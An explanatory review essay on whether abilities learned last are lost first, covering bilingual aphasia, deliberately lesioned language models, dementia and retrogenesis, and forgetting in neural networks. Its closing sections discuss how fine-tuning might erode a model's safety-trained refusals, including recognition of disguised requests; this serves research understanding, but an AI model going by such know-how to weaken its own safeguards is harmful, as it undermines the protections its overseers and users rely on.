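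The cut-off at age seven is somewhat arbitrary. Kuzmina and colleagues chose it partly by looking at a plot of the results, and choosing it this way can exaggerate the difference between the groups. However, seven is also roughly the age at which many of these people started school in their second language. The finding doesn't depend entirely on the cut-off, because across the whole sample the advantage of the first language grew with the age at which people had learned the second. Among late learners alone, the exact age of learning made a significant difference only to speaking.

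A more serious problem is that the ratio measures what people could do after the stroke, not how much they had lost. Let a1 and a2 be a person's scores in the two languages before the stroke, and k1 and k2 the fractions of those scores that remain. Then

ratio after the stroke = (a1 × k1) / (a2 × k2)

Someone might have scored 95% in their first language and 82% in their second before a stroke, a ratio of 1.16, which is also the average for late learners with aphasia. If the stroke halved both scores, the ratio would still be 1.16, even though neither language broke first. Kuzmina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the late learners' gap existed before the stroke.

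The best evidence on this point comes from 33 late learners who had reportedly been equally proficient in both languages. Their ratio was 1.09, smaller than the average for late learners but still significantly above 1. For speaking alone, it was 1.05, which was not significantly different from 1. So some of the first language's advantage may come from greater resistance to damage, but probably less than the headline figure of 16%.

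Even that comparison depends on people's own ratings of how well they used to speak, because none of the studies had formal tests from before the stroke. Such self-reports can be quite unreliable. Russell-Meill, Marte and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia*, describe a comparison of seven language-history questionnaires in which the same person ranked among the most bilingual on two and among the least bilingual on two others. They also warn that early and late learners tend to have had different lives. Many early learners grew up surrounded by both languages, while many late learners first encountered their second language as adult immigrants.

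### Language models with lesions

Researchers can test a neural network before and after damaging it, so they don't have to guess how well it did beforehand. Some networks also imitate a patient's history. *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* describes simulations of 13 Spanish-English speakers that account for when each person learned English and how much exposure they had to each language. In three studies published in 2026, researchers instead deliberately damaged general-purpose language models and tested whether the resulting errors resembled those of patients.

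Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to reproduce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia separately. They used OLMo, an ordinary language model, and OLMoE, a related model in which each layer contains 64 small subnetworks called experts and uses eight at a time. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one kind of aphasia and noted which parts contributed most to that training. They then damaged up to 2% of the parts in the original models, starting with those that had contributed most. One method was to overwrite the weights with random values.

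The models' scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test fell as the damage increased, and fell further than after random damage of the same size. When asked how it was, OLMoE with "Broca" damage gave little more than a yes, while "Wernicke" damage tended to produce repetitive or irrelevant answers. In OLMo, however, the two kinds of damage eventually lowered the score by similar amounts. The score measures only overall severity, so a lower score is weak evidence that a model has a particular kind of aphasia.

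Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and had it name the pictures from a standard test that 278 patients had taken. They sorted the responses into seven categories, including correct answers, words with a related meaning, invented words and no response. For 97.8% of patients, at least one damaged version of the model came close to the patient's totals in six or more categories.

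That figure is high largely because the researchers searched 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of units, each run with 50 random seeds, and kept the best match for each patient. When they drew only five combinations at random, at least one matched for about 35% of patients. Artificial profiles, which had realistic numbers of each error but no realistic relation between them, matched about 26%. The model's errors therefore combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but the resemblance is much looser than 97.8% suggests.

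LLaVA also rarely made one common kind of error, saying a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". These errors made up about 38% of responses in the patients who made them most, but at most about 8% in the model, even with damage to its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model not grouping words by sound when it finds them. When damage disrupts its choice of word, the model tends to produce a non-word instead.

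The differences were larger when models had to produce and understand longer stretches of language. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer, in five models with about a billion weights each. It used another AI model to check the outputs for symptoms of aphasia and compared them with 6,000 transcripts, most from patients. Signs of word-finding difficulty appeared in 22.2% of the transcripts and 0.3% of the models' outputs. The models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of transcripts, though part of this difference may be because the researchers always took the model's most probable next word. Symptoms that tend to occur together in patients mostly didn't do so in the models.

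Roll and colleagues found that damage to early layers mostly disrupted meaning and grammar, while damage somewhat past the middle produced more false starts and sound-like errors. The effects of a stroke also depend on where it occurs. If one fixed order of learning determined what breaks first, the location of the damage should matter much less.

None of the three studies tested the order of learning. Roll and colleagues came closest when they compared models before and after instruction tuning, the late training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models showed 81% fewer symptoms, in much the same proportions. This comparison shows how later training changes a model's general use of language, but not whether a damaged model would lose its tuning before older abilities. A direct test would be fairly easy to add to the picture-naming experiment. Researchers would need copies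 of the model saved at different points in training to find out when it learned each word. They could then check whether noise removes the late words first among those that are equally common and that the intact model names with equal confidence.

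## Does dementia reverse the order of development?

Dementia is a loss of mental abilities, caused by disease, that interferes with everyday life. It usually worsens over years, so doctors can follow the order in which a patient loses abilities. Relatives often notice that patients become childlike. In *Retrogenesis*, Reisberg, Franssen and colleagues (1999) argued that this resemblance is systematic. They proposed that brain ageing and Alzheimer's disease, the most common dementia, reverse the order of human development, a process they called retrogenesis.

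Retrogenesis differs slightly from the reverse-order claim, because development includes more than learning. Children learn from other people how to handle money, but they become able to hold up their heads largely because their muscles and nervous systems mature.

### The staging scale

The hypothesis rests largely on Functional Assessment Staging (FAST), a scale for judging how far the disease has advanced, which the American psychiatrist Barry Reisberg published in the 1980s. The scale has seven stages, the last two divided into substages. *Retrogenesis theory in Alzheimer's disease* (Rogers and Arango Lasprilla, 2006) matched the stages to the ages at which children gain the same abilities. The table shows most of the matches.

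| Stage | Ability the patient loses | Age at which children gain it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Holding a job | 12–18 years |
| 4 | Managing money | 8–12 years |
| 5 | Choosing suitable clothes | 5–7 years |
| 6a | Dressing without help | 5 years |
| 6b | Showering without help | 4 years |
| 6c | Using the toilet without help | 4 years |
| 6d | Bladder control | 3–4½ years |
| 6e | Bowel control | 2–3 years |
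| 7c | Walking | 1 year |
| 7d | Sitting up | 6–10 months |
| 7e | Smiling | 2–4 months |
| 7f | Holding up the head | 1–3 months |

Patients also lose abilities at about the speed children gain them, until stage 7. Reisberg, Gandotra and colleagues, in an encyclopedia article also called *Retrogenesis*, estimate that patients lose bowel control three to four years after they become unable to choose their clothes. Children take about as long to progress from bowel control to choosing their clothes. The whole disease lasts roughly 20 years, about as long as it takes to grow from birth to young adulthood. In stage 7, however, patients lose over many years what infants gain in about 18 months.

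Some infant reflexes, such as automatic sucking and grasping, also return. They normally disappear in the first few years of life. In a 1997 study that Rogers and Arango Lasprilla describe, Franssen and colleagues found at least one such reflex in under 1% of people at stages 1 to 3 and under 5% at stages 4 and 5, but in 85% at stages 7a and 7b and 97% at 7c and 7d. FAST doesn't rate these reflexes, so their return is separate evidence for the hypothesis. It fits Jackson's idea of dissolution particularly well, because the reflex circuits probably survive throughout life under the control of the frontal lobes, and the reflexes reappear when disease weakens that control. But other frontal damage can release them too, so their return doesn't necessarily mean that the whole brain is reversing its development.

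### Is the order built into the scale?

Part of this order would appear in almost any progressive disease. A person who can't hold up their head can't sit up unaided, and a person who can't sit up can't walk, so walking can't be the last of the three to go. Jakobson's argument about stops and fricatives had the same structure. The earlier stages are more informative, because neither managing money nor dressing requires the other. But managing money is also more complicated than dressing, and most people practise it less, so learning it later is only one possible reason for losing it sooner.

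Critics can also object to how clinicians treat exceptions to the expected order. Reisberg, Gandotra and colleagues often attribute these to other conditions, such as arthritis or a broken hip, which can stop a patient from walking well before stage 7. They are surely right about some patients, but if researchers can explain every exception this way, no patient can count against the hypothesis. *The Implementation of Infant Anoesis and Adult Autonoesis* (Pirani, 2025) describes the matching of dementia to childhood ages as the cornerstone for developing staging tools, including FAST. A clinician who uses such a tool to sort patients into stages risks circularity if they then cite the stages as proof of the order.

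Supporters have a partial answer. In 1992 Sclan and Reisberg tested whether patients lose the abilities in the scale's order, and reported that they mostly do. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla add that the order in which children gain these abilities varies about as much as the order in which patients lose them. They also note that FAST stages correlate strongly with other dementia tests, and with shrinkage of the hippocampus and cell loss found after death. However, these correlations show only that the scale tracks severity, which it could do even if the order of loss did not reverse the order of development.

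The choice of abilities matters more, I think it is fair to say of any such scale, than the scoring of them.

FAST leaves out most memory abilities. Forgetting recent events is usually the first sign of Alzheimer's disease, yet a five-year-old can report what happened yesterday. A scale based on memory would therefore give patients who forget recent events a much younger "age" than one based on handling money and dressing.

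### Patients and children on the same tests

A more direct approach is to give patients and children the same tests. In 2013 Rubial-Álvarez, de Sola and colleagues did this with 181 children aged 4 to 12 and 148 adults, who ranged from healthy to having moderately severe Alzheimer's disease. Scores rose with age in the children and fell with severity in the adults, as retrogenesis predicts. The order of skills matched less well. Patients typically lose complex everyday skills, such as handling money, before basic ones, such as washing, but the children were gaining both at the same time.

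De Mello, Abrisqueta-Gomez and colleagues (2008), in *Involution of categorical thinking processes in Alzheimer's disease*, compared how 19 Alzheimer's patients and 30 children aged 7, 10 or 14 sorted 30 pictures into groups, and recorded their reasons. People can group things by concrete experience, such as putting a cat with a bed because cats sleep on beds. Older children use categories more often than younger children do, for example putting a cat with a horse because both are animals.

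Patients with moderate disease sorted like 7-year-olds, and both groups relied on concrete experience about 70% of the time. Patients with mild disease sorted like the 10- and 14-year-olds, using categories about 60% of the time. But each group had only 9 or 10 people, so finding no significant difference between two groups is weak evidence that they are alike.

The same people also had to recall the pictures, and neither group of patients matched a single childhood age across both sorting and recall. The patients with moderate dementia remembered fewer pictures than any group of children on every recall test. The patients with mild dementia, who sorted like 10- to 14-year-olds, did no better than 7-year-olds when they recalled the pictures immediately, and did worse than them after a delay.

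Defenders of retrogenesis accept that patients differ from children of the matching age. Reisberg, Gandotra and colleagues point out that patients have a lifetime of skills behind them and may occasionally say words they seemed to have lost. Rogers and Arango Lasprilla note that patients concentrate for longer than the children and may be better at buttons and laces. These qualifications are reasonable, and the matched ages may still help carers judge how much supervision a patient needs. But if patients can be better or worse than the matching child on a given task, the matched age is little help in predicting which ability they will lose next.

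Brain activity shows a similar overall match between dementia and development in reverse. In *Electroencephalogram features support the retrogenesis hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease*, Saraiva, Becker and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They trained a statistical model on recordings from 510 older adults to predict scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common 30-point dementia test. Its predictions were off by 2.53 points on average. When the researchers applied the model to recordings from 696 children, the predicted scores rose with age, with a correlation of 0.73.

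So some of the electrical features that accompany poor cognition in old age also accompany immaturity, which is striking because the model had learned only from older adults. However, the model gives each person a single score. Two people can have the same overall score and quite different abilities, as de Mello and colleagues' patients and children did, so the correlation can't establish the order in which abilities are lost.

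Retrogenesis is also supposed to apply to healthy ageing. Procedural memory (memory for skills and habits) matures earlier in childhood than declarative memory (memory for facts and events), so it should decline later. Xie, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *The retrogenesis of age-related decline in declarative and procedural memory*, tested this in 28 younger adults and 27 healthy older adults, with average ages of 24 and 68.

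To test procedural memory, the researchers had younger and older adults press a button matching the position of a face on a screen. The positions mostly followed a repeating ten-step pattern that nobody noticed. People who have picked up such a pattern without realising it slow down when the positions become random. Both groups slowed down on the first day, the older adults by about half as much. A day later only the younger adults slowed down, so there was no sign that the older adults had retained the pattern. The older adults could still recognise pictures from the day before better than chance. Procedural memory, the system that matured first, therefore appeared to have declined more.

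Older adults recognised drawings of real objects better than drawings of invented ones, which Xie and colleagues saw as retrogenesis within declarative memory. Younger adults did too, which suggests that real objects are simply easier to remember. It is more useful to compare the older adults' relative losses on each type of drawing. On a recognition measure where 0 means chance, their score after ten minutes was 35% below the younger adults' for real objects (1.62 against 2.51) and 40% below for invented ones (0.54 against 0.90). After a day, the gap was larger for real objects (54%) than for invented ones (48%).

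Both tasks measured new learning rather than the survival of old skills, and the researchers suggest that two memory systems this separate may not be comparable in this way. The expected order does appear in Alzheimer's disease, where patients keep procedural memory into the late stages, according to *Memory Impairments* (2026).

### Late-maturing brain regions

Brain scans provide better evidence for a link between late development and early decline. *A common brain network links development, aging, and vulnerability to disease* (Douaud, Groves and colleagues, 2014) analysed scans of 484 healthy people aged 8 to 85. The researchers used an algorithm to find sets of regions whose structure varied together from person to person, without specifying any regions in advance. One set developed relatively late, during adolescence, and deteriorated earlier and faster than the rest of the brain. It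 consisted largely of regions that combine information from several senses, and it was especially vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

*The effects of genetic and modifiable risk factors on brain regions* (Manuello, Min and colleagues, 2024) examined the same network in 39,676 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The volume of grey matter in the network fell at an accelerating rate with age, and age accounted for 30% of the differences between people. The volunteers were middle-aged or older, so the study confirms that the network declines but cannot confirm that it develops late. Diabetes, traffic pollution and frequent drinking were also associated with lower volumes, though their effects were small.

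Other recent studies offer less direct evidence. *Cortical similarity networks in the rat brain* (2026) measured how similar pairs of brain regions were in structure. Pairs that became more similar fastest in early life tended to become less similar fastest in old age, with a correlation of −0.55 between the two changes. This correlation relates the sizes of the changes and does not show that their order reversed. Pini, Margoni and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental brain programmes and biomarker activation in Alzheimer's disease*, cite a network in the motor cortex that helps to coordinate movement and is vulnerable in Parkinson's disease. The network is absent at birth but identifiable by 11 months, so it is hardly among the last parts of the brain to develop.

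Reisberg, Gandotra and colleagues suggest that myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, explains the link. The brain goes on producing myelin throughout life, so the newest pathways have had the least time to build up their sheaths and may be the least protected. *Integrating Retrogenesis Theory to Alzheimer's Disease Pathology* describes another proposal, that the regions most responsive to growth signals are also the most vulnerable. Late maturation and early decline could then both result from an unusual capacity for change.

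The main alternative to retrogenesis is that abilities fail in the order in which the disease reaches the brain regions they depend on. Alzheimer's disease typically begins in the entorhinal cortex, then spreads to the neighbouring hippocampus and later through much of the neocortex. Patients therefore have trouble forming new memories first, regardless of when in development they gained that ability.

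Supporters reply that the damage follows a route through the brain that reverses development. Heiko and Eva Braak reported in 1996 that Alzheimer's damage spreads through the neocortex in roughly the reverse of the order in which its regions acquire myelin. But this doesn't explain where the damage starts. Pini and colleagues count both the hippocampus and the association cortex, which combines different kinds of information, as late-maturing. The association cortex keeps maturing into adulthood, while the hippocampus stops growing in early adolescence. A strict reversal should therefore begin in the association cortex, yet the disease reaches the hippocampus first.

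### Semantic dementia

If the route of the disease determines which abilities are lost first, a dementia that starts elsewhere in the brain should produce a different order. Semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of words and concepts, starts towards the front of the temporal lobes. Patients still speak fluently, at least early on, but with fewer and vaguer words. Hodges and colleagues (1995) followed a patient, J.L., who at first named a picture of a swan correctly, later called it a "bird", and eventually called it an "animal".

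Familiar concepts last longest. Lambon Ralph and colleagues found in 1998 that patients' success in naming pictures depended on how familiar the concept was, how common its name was and how early in life people usually learn the name. These properties are hard to separate, as in the aphasia studies.

Naming also fails before recognition. A patient who can't say "swan" may still point to the swan when somebody says the word. In 2004 the psychologist Timothy Rogers and colleagues reproduced this in a neural network that linked names, descriptions and the appearance of objects through a shared layer of units. As they removed connections, the network got worse at naming faster than it got worse at matching words to pictures. Naming a swan requires the network to produce one particular word, whereas matching requires only enough information to choose the swan over the alternatives. The same knowledge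 can therefore seem lost on one test and present on another for reasons unrelated to when the patient learned it.

The early loss of unfamiliar concepts in semantic dementia looks compatible with Ribot's law, since these concepts are often learned late. But contrary to the law, Graham and Hodges reported in 1997 that patients with semantic dementia recalled recent events in their lives better than events from childhood and early adulthood. Patients with Alzheimer's disease recalled the earlier events better.

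Consolidation theory offers an explanation for why people with semantic dementia recall recent events better than old ones. It holds that recent memories still depend on the hippocampus, which the disease was thought to spare, while old memories depend on the neocortex, which it damages. But later scans showed that the hippocampus often shrinks in semantic dementia too. The pattern may also be partly due to the way memory is tested. Westmacott and colleagues reported in 2001 that one patient recalled recent events no better than old ones when tested with family photographs instead of verbal questions. People who have lost many words may find it hardest to describe periods of life that they haven't talked about for years.

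Even with these doubts, the disease helps to separate the effects of familiarity and recency, which are usually hard to tell apart. Suppose a patient learned the word "swan" at three but has seldom used it since, and last year met a new neighbour whom they now see daily. The patient should keep "swan" for longer if the date of learning decides what survives, but is more likely to keep the neighbour's name if familiarity does. Snowden and colleagues reported in 1994 that patients with semantic dementia best retain names and meanings that are part of their current daily lives, which favours familiarity. Wang and Bagci's finding about common country-capital pairs suggests something similar happens in language models.

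Familiarity doesn't explain everything, however. A patient may remember an outing last week, which they have barely rehearsed, better than a childhood story they have told many times. The location of the damage affects which system is impaired, and practice seems to affect which memories survive within it.

### Networks that lose connections

Alzheimer's disease also destroys synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and researchers have imitated this loss in associative-memory networks. Such a network stores a memory as a pattern of active units by strengthening the connections between those units, and it can then recover the whole pattern from a part. Horn, Ruppin and colleagues modelled Alzheimer's disease in 1993 by deleting connections and strengthening the remaining ones to compensate, much as the brain's remaining synapses tend to grow larger when others disappear. In 1995 Ruppin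 and Reggia reported that a network of this general kind kept older memories better than recent ones as the damage spread.

A simplified version shows how compensation can favour older memories. If a fraction d of the connections disappears, the signal that supports a stored memory falls to 1 − d of its former strength. Multiplying every surviving connection by

c = 1 / (1 − d)

brings the average signal back to 1. Suppose that memory A is stored before any damage, with a signal of 1. The network then loses 20% of its connections, and the remaining ones become 1.25 times as strong, so A's signal returns to 1. Memory B is stored next. It can use only 80% of the original connections, so its signal is 0.8. If the same damage and compensation happen again, A stays at 1 and B at 0.8. Compensation also amplifies interference from other memories, so as the damage continues, B becomes unrecoverable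 first.

A's advantage over B depends entirely on the compensation rule. Without compensation, both memories would end with a signal of 0.64. If the network strengthened new learning by the same factor as its existing connections, B would start level with A and stay there. The rule also treats two memories stored before the damage began the same, even if one is decades older. In this version, B is weaker because a damaged network stored it, which is closer to anterograde than to retrograde amnesia. A language model pruned after training learns nothing between deletions, so this mechanism would not protect its older abilities.

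## Do neural networks forget in the reverse of the order they learned?

Researchers can record when a neural network learns each example, train it on something else, and check which examples it then gets wrong. Within a single task, networks mostly forget what they learned late, but when they are trained on several tasks in sequence, they forget the earlier ones.

### A shared order of learning

Different networks learn examples in much the same order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, starting each copy from different random weights. They scored each image by how often the copies classified it correctly over the whole of training, so images learned early scored high. The scores from two separate groups of copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 with DenseNet, a different design, and still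 0.87 with the older AlexNet, even though AlexNet made nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

Copies of a network seem to learn images in a similar order because of patterns that the images share. When researchers gave a set of animal photographs random labels, the networks could only memorise them, and each copy did so in its own order. The order also depends on the kind of learner. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned a set of small photographs in an order that correlated only 0.35 with that of the neural networks.

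Different language models also learn grammar in a similar order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) tested models on 67 points of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct sentence, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell", a higher probability than the faulty one, such as "This car had talked to Bell". The paper compared two sizes of GPT-2 at stages of training when both predicted text equally well. The two models' scores on the 67 points had a correlation above 0.9. They also largely agreed on individual pairs, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

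If nearly every network learns the same examples late, a network may forget those examples first because they are hard, unusual or mislabelled, rather than because it learned them late.

### Forgetting within a task

Networks forget some examples even while they are still training on them. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network misclassified a training example that it had classified correctly the previous time. Across five runs, the networks learned and never forgot 91.7% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks tended to forget an example more often if they first learned it later in training, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The measure probably understates the link, because a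 network has little time left to forget an example that it first learns near the end.

Another of their experiments suggests why some examples are so hard to forget. The researchers took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a new network on the two groups in turn. Training on the forgettable images did little harm to performance on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images greatly reduced performance on the forgettable ones. A photograph of a plane against a clear sky has a lot in common with other pictures of planes, so a network gets far more practice on ordinary planes from learning unusual ones than the other way round. Ribot explained the survival of old memories by rehearsal, and easy examples may survive for a similar reason, since training on other examples also gives the network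 practice on them.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separated learning from forgetting more cleanly. They split a training set randomly in half and trained a network on the first half until it got every example right. They then trained it on only the second half and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half. They compared examples that are hard for different reasons.

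| Kind of example | How the researchers produced it | When the network learned it | What happened during the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Gave 10% of the images a random wrong label | Often late | Forgot it quickly |
| Rare | Made some subgroups much smaller than others | Late | Forgot it slowly, if at all |
| Complex | Mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with simple MNIST digits | Late | Mostly kept it |

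Learning time therefore predicted forgetting time poorly. In random pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, the network forgot the mislabelled image sooner about 94% of the time, but had learned it later only about 74% of the time. In the experiment on rare examples, a subgroup's size strongly predicted when the network learned its members but hardly predicted when it forgot them.

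Maini and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical analysis of a simple linear classifier. If a picture of a plane is mislabelled "horse", the second half of the data contains many similar planes with the right label, and training on them moves the network's prediction back towards "plane". A rare example resembles almost nothing in the second half, so new training neither reinforces nor corrects it, and the network forgets it only through slow, random drift. A complex example does have similar examples in the second half, so the network keeps training on the same distinction. This explanation assumes a reasonably large learning rate, since a network taking very small steps can learn the second half without forgetting the first.

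Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found a pattern much closer to the reverse-order claim. They split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, into two tasks of 50 classes each. They trained ten networks on the first task for 100 passes through the data, then on the second for another 100. They measured how quickly a network learned an image by the share of passes after which it classified the image correctly:

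learning speed = (number of passes with a correct answer) / (total passes)

The networks mostly kept the images they had learned quickly and lost those they had learned slowly. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995.

That number probably overstates the link between learning speed and remembering. The researchers grouped images by the share of networks that remembered them and averaged the learning speed within each group, which removes most of the variation between individual images. They also counted an image as remembered only if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks, so images that a network never learned, which also have low learning speeds, count as not remembered. Still, their plots of individual images show many that the networks learned late in the first task and forgot almost as soon as the second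 began. The pattern also held on other datasets and in smaller networks.

These networks lost their late-learned images, while Maini and colleagues' networks kept the complex ones, most likely because the second task contained none of the original classes and so gave the networks no practice at the harder distinctions. Replay partly restores that practice. When Hacohen and Tuytelaars mixed some of the old images into the second task, the networks forgot less, and the more old images they included, the more of the slowly learned ones survived. The most useful images to replay were those learned at intermediate speed, because the network would remember the fastest-learned ones anyway and would probably lose the slowest. On CIFAR-10, choosing images this way instead of at random raised average accuracy from 87.7% to 89.0% when the network could keep only 4% of the data.

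The evidence for this pattern is weaker in language models. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on two-choice questions from 21 tests. They then trained it on the same questions with random answers and noted when its confidence in each right answer fell to 60%. Finally, they trained it on the right answers again and noted when its confidence recovered. The questions it relearned first tended to be those it had forgotten last. Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation as consistent across tests but modest. They suggest that the model already had most of the abilities it needed, so the order of learning may have reflected its initial state more than the difficulty of the questions.

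The researchers measured the learning order in this experiment after the forgetting, so it is an order of relearning. Training on random answers is also a direct attack on the task rather than a perturbation. Another part of the study comes closer to one. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately, but it answered almost at random when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Across all the tests, what the model lost depended mainly on which skill the researchers measured and much less on which one they had attacked, so some skills seem fragile under many kinds of training.

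Much of the forgotten knowledge was also still in the model, though the model could no longer use it. After the model had stopped giving the right answers, a simple classifier could still identify them from its internal activity. Many of the memories that people lose after electroconvulsive therapy are likewise inaccessible rather than erased.

### Forgetting between tasks

When a network learns whole tasks one after another, it forgets earlier tasks before later ones because of catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current data only. Without the old data, nothing prevents those adjustments from undoing what the network learned before.

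*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* compares two ways of measuring the damage. Let L be the network's error on task A after a given course of training. Then

forgetting of A = L(A, then B) − L(A only)

order gap on A = L(A, then B) − L(B, then A)

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is w² on task A and (w − 1)² on task B. The error on A is lowest at w = 0, and the error on B is lowest at w = 1. Training on A and then B leaves w at 1, where the error on A is 1. Training on A alone, or on B and then A, leaves w at 0, where the error on A is 0. The forgetting and the order gap are therefore both 1.

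*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* reports nearly the same equality in real networks. The networks learned pairs of two-way tasks, such as telling 0s from 1s and then 2s from 3s. Across many pairs and several datasets, the rank correlation between forgetting and the order gap was between 0.96 and 1.00. This result nearly follows from the setup, because a network finishes near the best weights for the last task it learns, regardless of what it learned before. The last task's advantage therefore doesn't show that the network learned it more durably.

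The size of the loss depended heavily on whether the tasks shared outputs. When each task had its own output units, learning B lowered accuracy on a well-learned A by about 1 percentage point on average. When the tasks shared the same two outputs, the average drop was between 19 and 35 points. In one run, accuracy on the old task fell from 99% to about 16% within tens of training steps. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so at 16% the network must still have been telling the classes apart but giving them the wrong labels. Language models fall somewhere between these cases, since they use the same outputs for every task but the prompt usually indicates which task they face.

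How well the network had learned A also mattered. In the example with one weight, moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the error on A by only 0.01, because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. If training on A had stopped halfway, at 0.5, a move of the same size would raise the error by 0.11. On CIFAR-10, when each task had its own outputs, the slope of the error curve accounted for 57% of the early damage to half-learned tasks and 25% of the damage to well-learned ones. A half-learned behaviour can therefore start to deteriorate immediately, whether it is old or new.

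With more than two tasks, similarity to the latest task can matter more than age. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, derived upper limits on forgetting for a learner that sees each example once. They assumed error curves shaped like a bowl, which is simpler than the real ones. In their analysis, the difference between an old task and a later task j adds to the limit with a weight of

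(q + 2) × q^(T − j)

where T is the number of tasks and q gets smaller as the amount of data per task grows. If q is 0.5, the last task has a weight of 2.5 and the task three places before it has a weight of about 0.3. With a great deal of data per task, only the difference from the last task still counts. An old task whose best weights lie close to those of the last one is then fairly safe, however long ago the network learned it. This is a limit on how bad forgetting can get, so actual losses may follow a different pattern.

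Practice can also protect old tasks. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network ten yes/no tasks about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Each time they added a task, they split training evenly between the new task and practice on the old ones until the network reached 95% accuracy on all of them. At each point they also trained a copy of the network on the next task alone, to see how fast it forgot the others.

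The more rounds of practice a task had received, the more slowly the copies forgot it. But among tasks practised for only one round, those learned later lasted longer, apart from the first two. The reverse-order claim predicts the opposite. Perhaps a network that already knows many related tasks can learn another with smaller changes to its weights. The experiment is unusually informative because the network had mastered all the old tasks before the researchers disturbed it, so the result doesn't simply reflect where training stopped.

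### Memories that overwrite one another

Associative-memory networks, which researchers have used to imitate Alzheimer's disease, can also favour recent memories. The best-known version, the Hopfield network, stores every pattern with the same strength. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) explains that a Hopfield network with N units can hold up to about 0.138N random patterns, or about 138 for 1,000 units. If it stores more than that, it loses all of them at once, both old and new.

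In 1986 the physicist Giorgio Parisi found that capping the strength of each connection prevents this collapse. Every new pattern pushes each connection up or down by a small fixed amount. A connection at the cap stays there if pushed further in the same direction, but still moves if pushed the other way. As more patterns arrive, old pushes therefore have less effect on the connections than recent ones. In Parisi's simulations, a network of N units could retrieve the last 0.04N patterns (40 for a network with 1,000 units), no matter how many had come before.

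Lepre worked out how this network recalls patterns when random noise disturbs its units. Interference from other memories is the same for patterns of every age, but older patterns have weaker signals, so noise removes the oldest memories first. Raising the noise from zero to a moderately high level cut the age of the oldest retrievable pattern by a factor of about ten. The last-learned memories are therefore the last to break under this perturbation, which involves no further training.

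Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, studied a related family of networks in which a memory's strength falls steadily with age. At its best setting, their main model could hold about 0.06N patterns, less than half as many as the Hopfield network. They calculated that the network never forgets a pattern that returns often enough. Suppose that a memory starts with a strength of 1, that storing anything else reduces it by 10%, and that the network can recall it only while its strength is above 0.35. A memory stored once falls below that limit after ten more arrive. If the network stores the same memory every twelfth time, what remains of the earlier copies adds to the new one, and after the first repetition the memory's strength never falls below 0.40.

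### Which pattern fits a safety-trained model?

Hacohen and Tuytelaars's experiment showed both patterns, which are compatible because one compares blocks of training and the other compares examples within a block. Accuracy on the whole first task fell sharply as the networks learned the second. The recent task outlasted the old one because the weights fit the latest block best. Among the first task's images, which the networks had seen for equally long, those learned quickly outlasted those learned slowly, because the easier images have more support from the rest of the data.

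Pretraining followed by safety training looks more like a sequence of tasks. Models learn refusals late because safety training comes after pretraining, so we can infer little about refusals as a whole from the fragility of examples that a network finds hard. That fragility may be relevant *within* safety training. If a model learns to refuse blunt requests before it learns to recognise disguised ones, it might lose the ability to recognise disguised ones first.

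Real training stages only partly resemble laboratory task sequences, since Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting between real stages than the laboratory sequences had suggested. Where the comparison holds, it gives no reason to expect refusals to break first *because* they were learned last. At the end of training, the weights should suit recent behaviours at least as well as old ones.

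After further fine-tuning, safety training is no longer the last task. Its recency might still help a little, but the content of the new data probably matters more. A company's documents may include no refusals, which would make refusals like Maini and colleagues' rare examples. If the data consists of requests that the model answers, refusals are more like their mislabelled examples, because many similar requests now call for a different response.

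## Why might late learning be more fragile?

Hacohen and Tuytelaars's networks mostly forgot images they had learned slowly, and people with aphasia tend to lose words they learned late. Results like these have at least three possible explanations.

- **Strength.** The training data support some things better than others, and a network both learns these sooner and keeps them longer.
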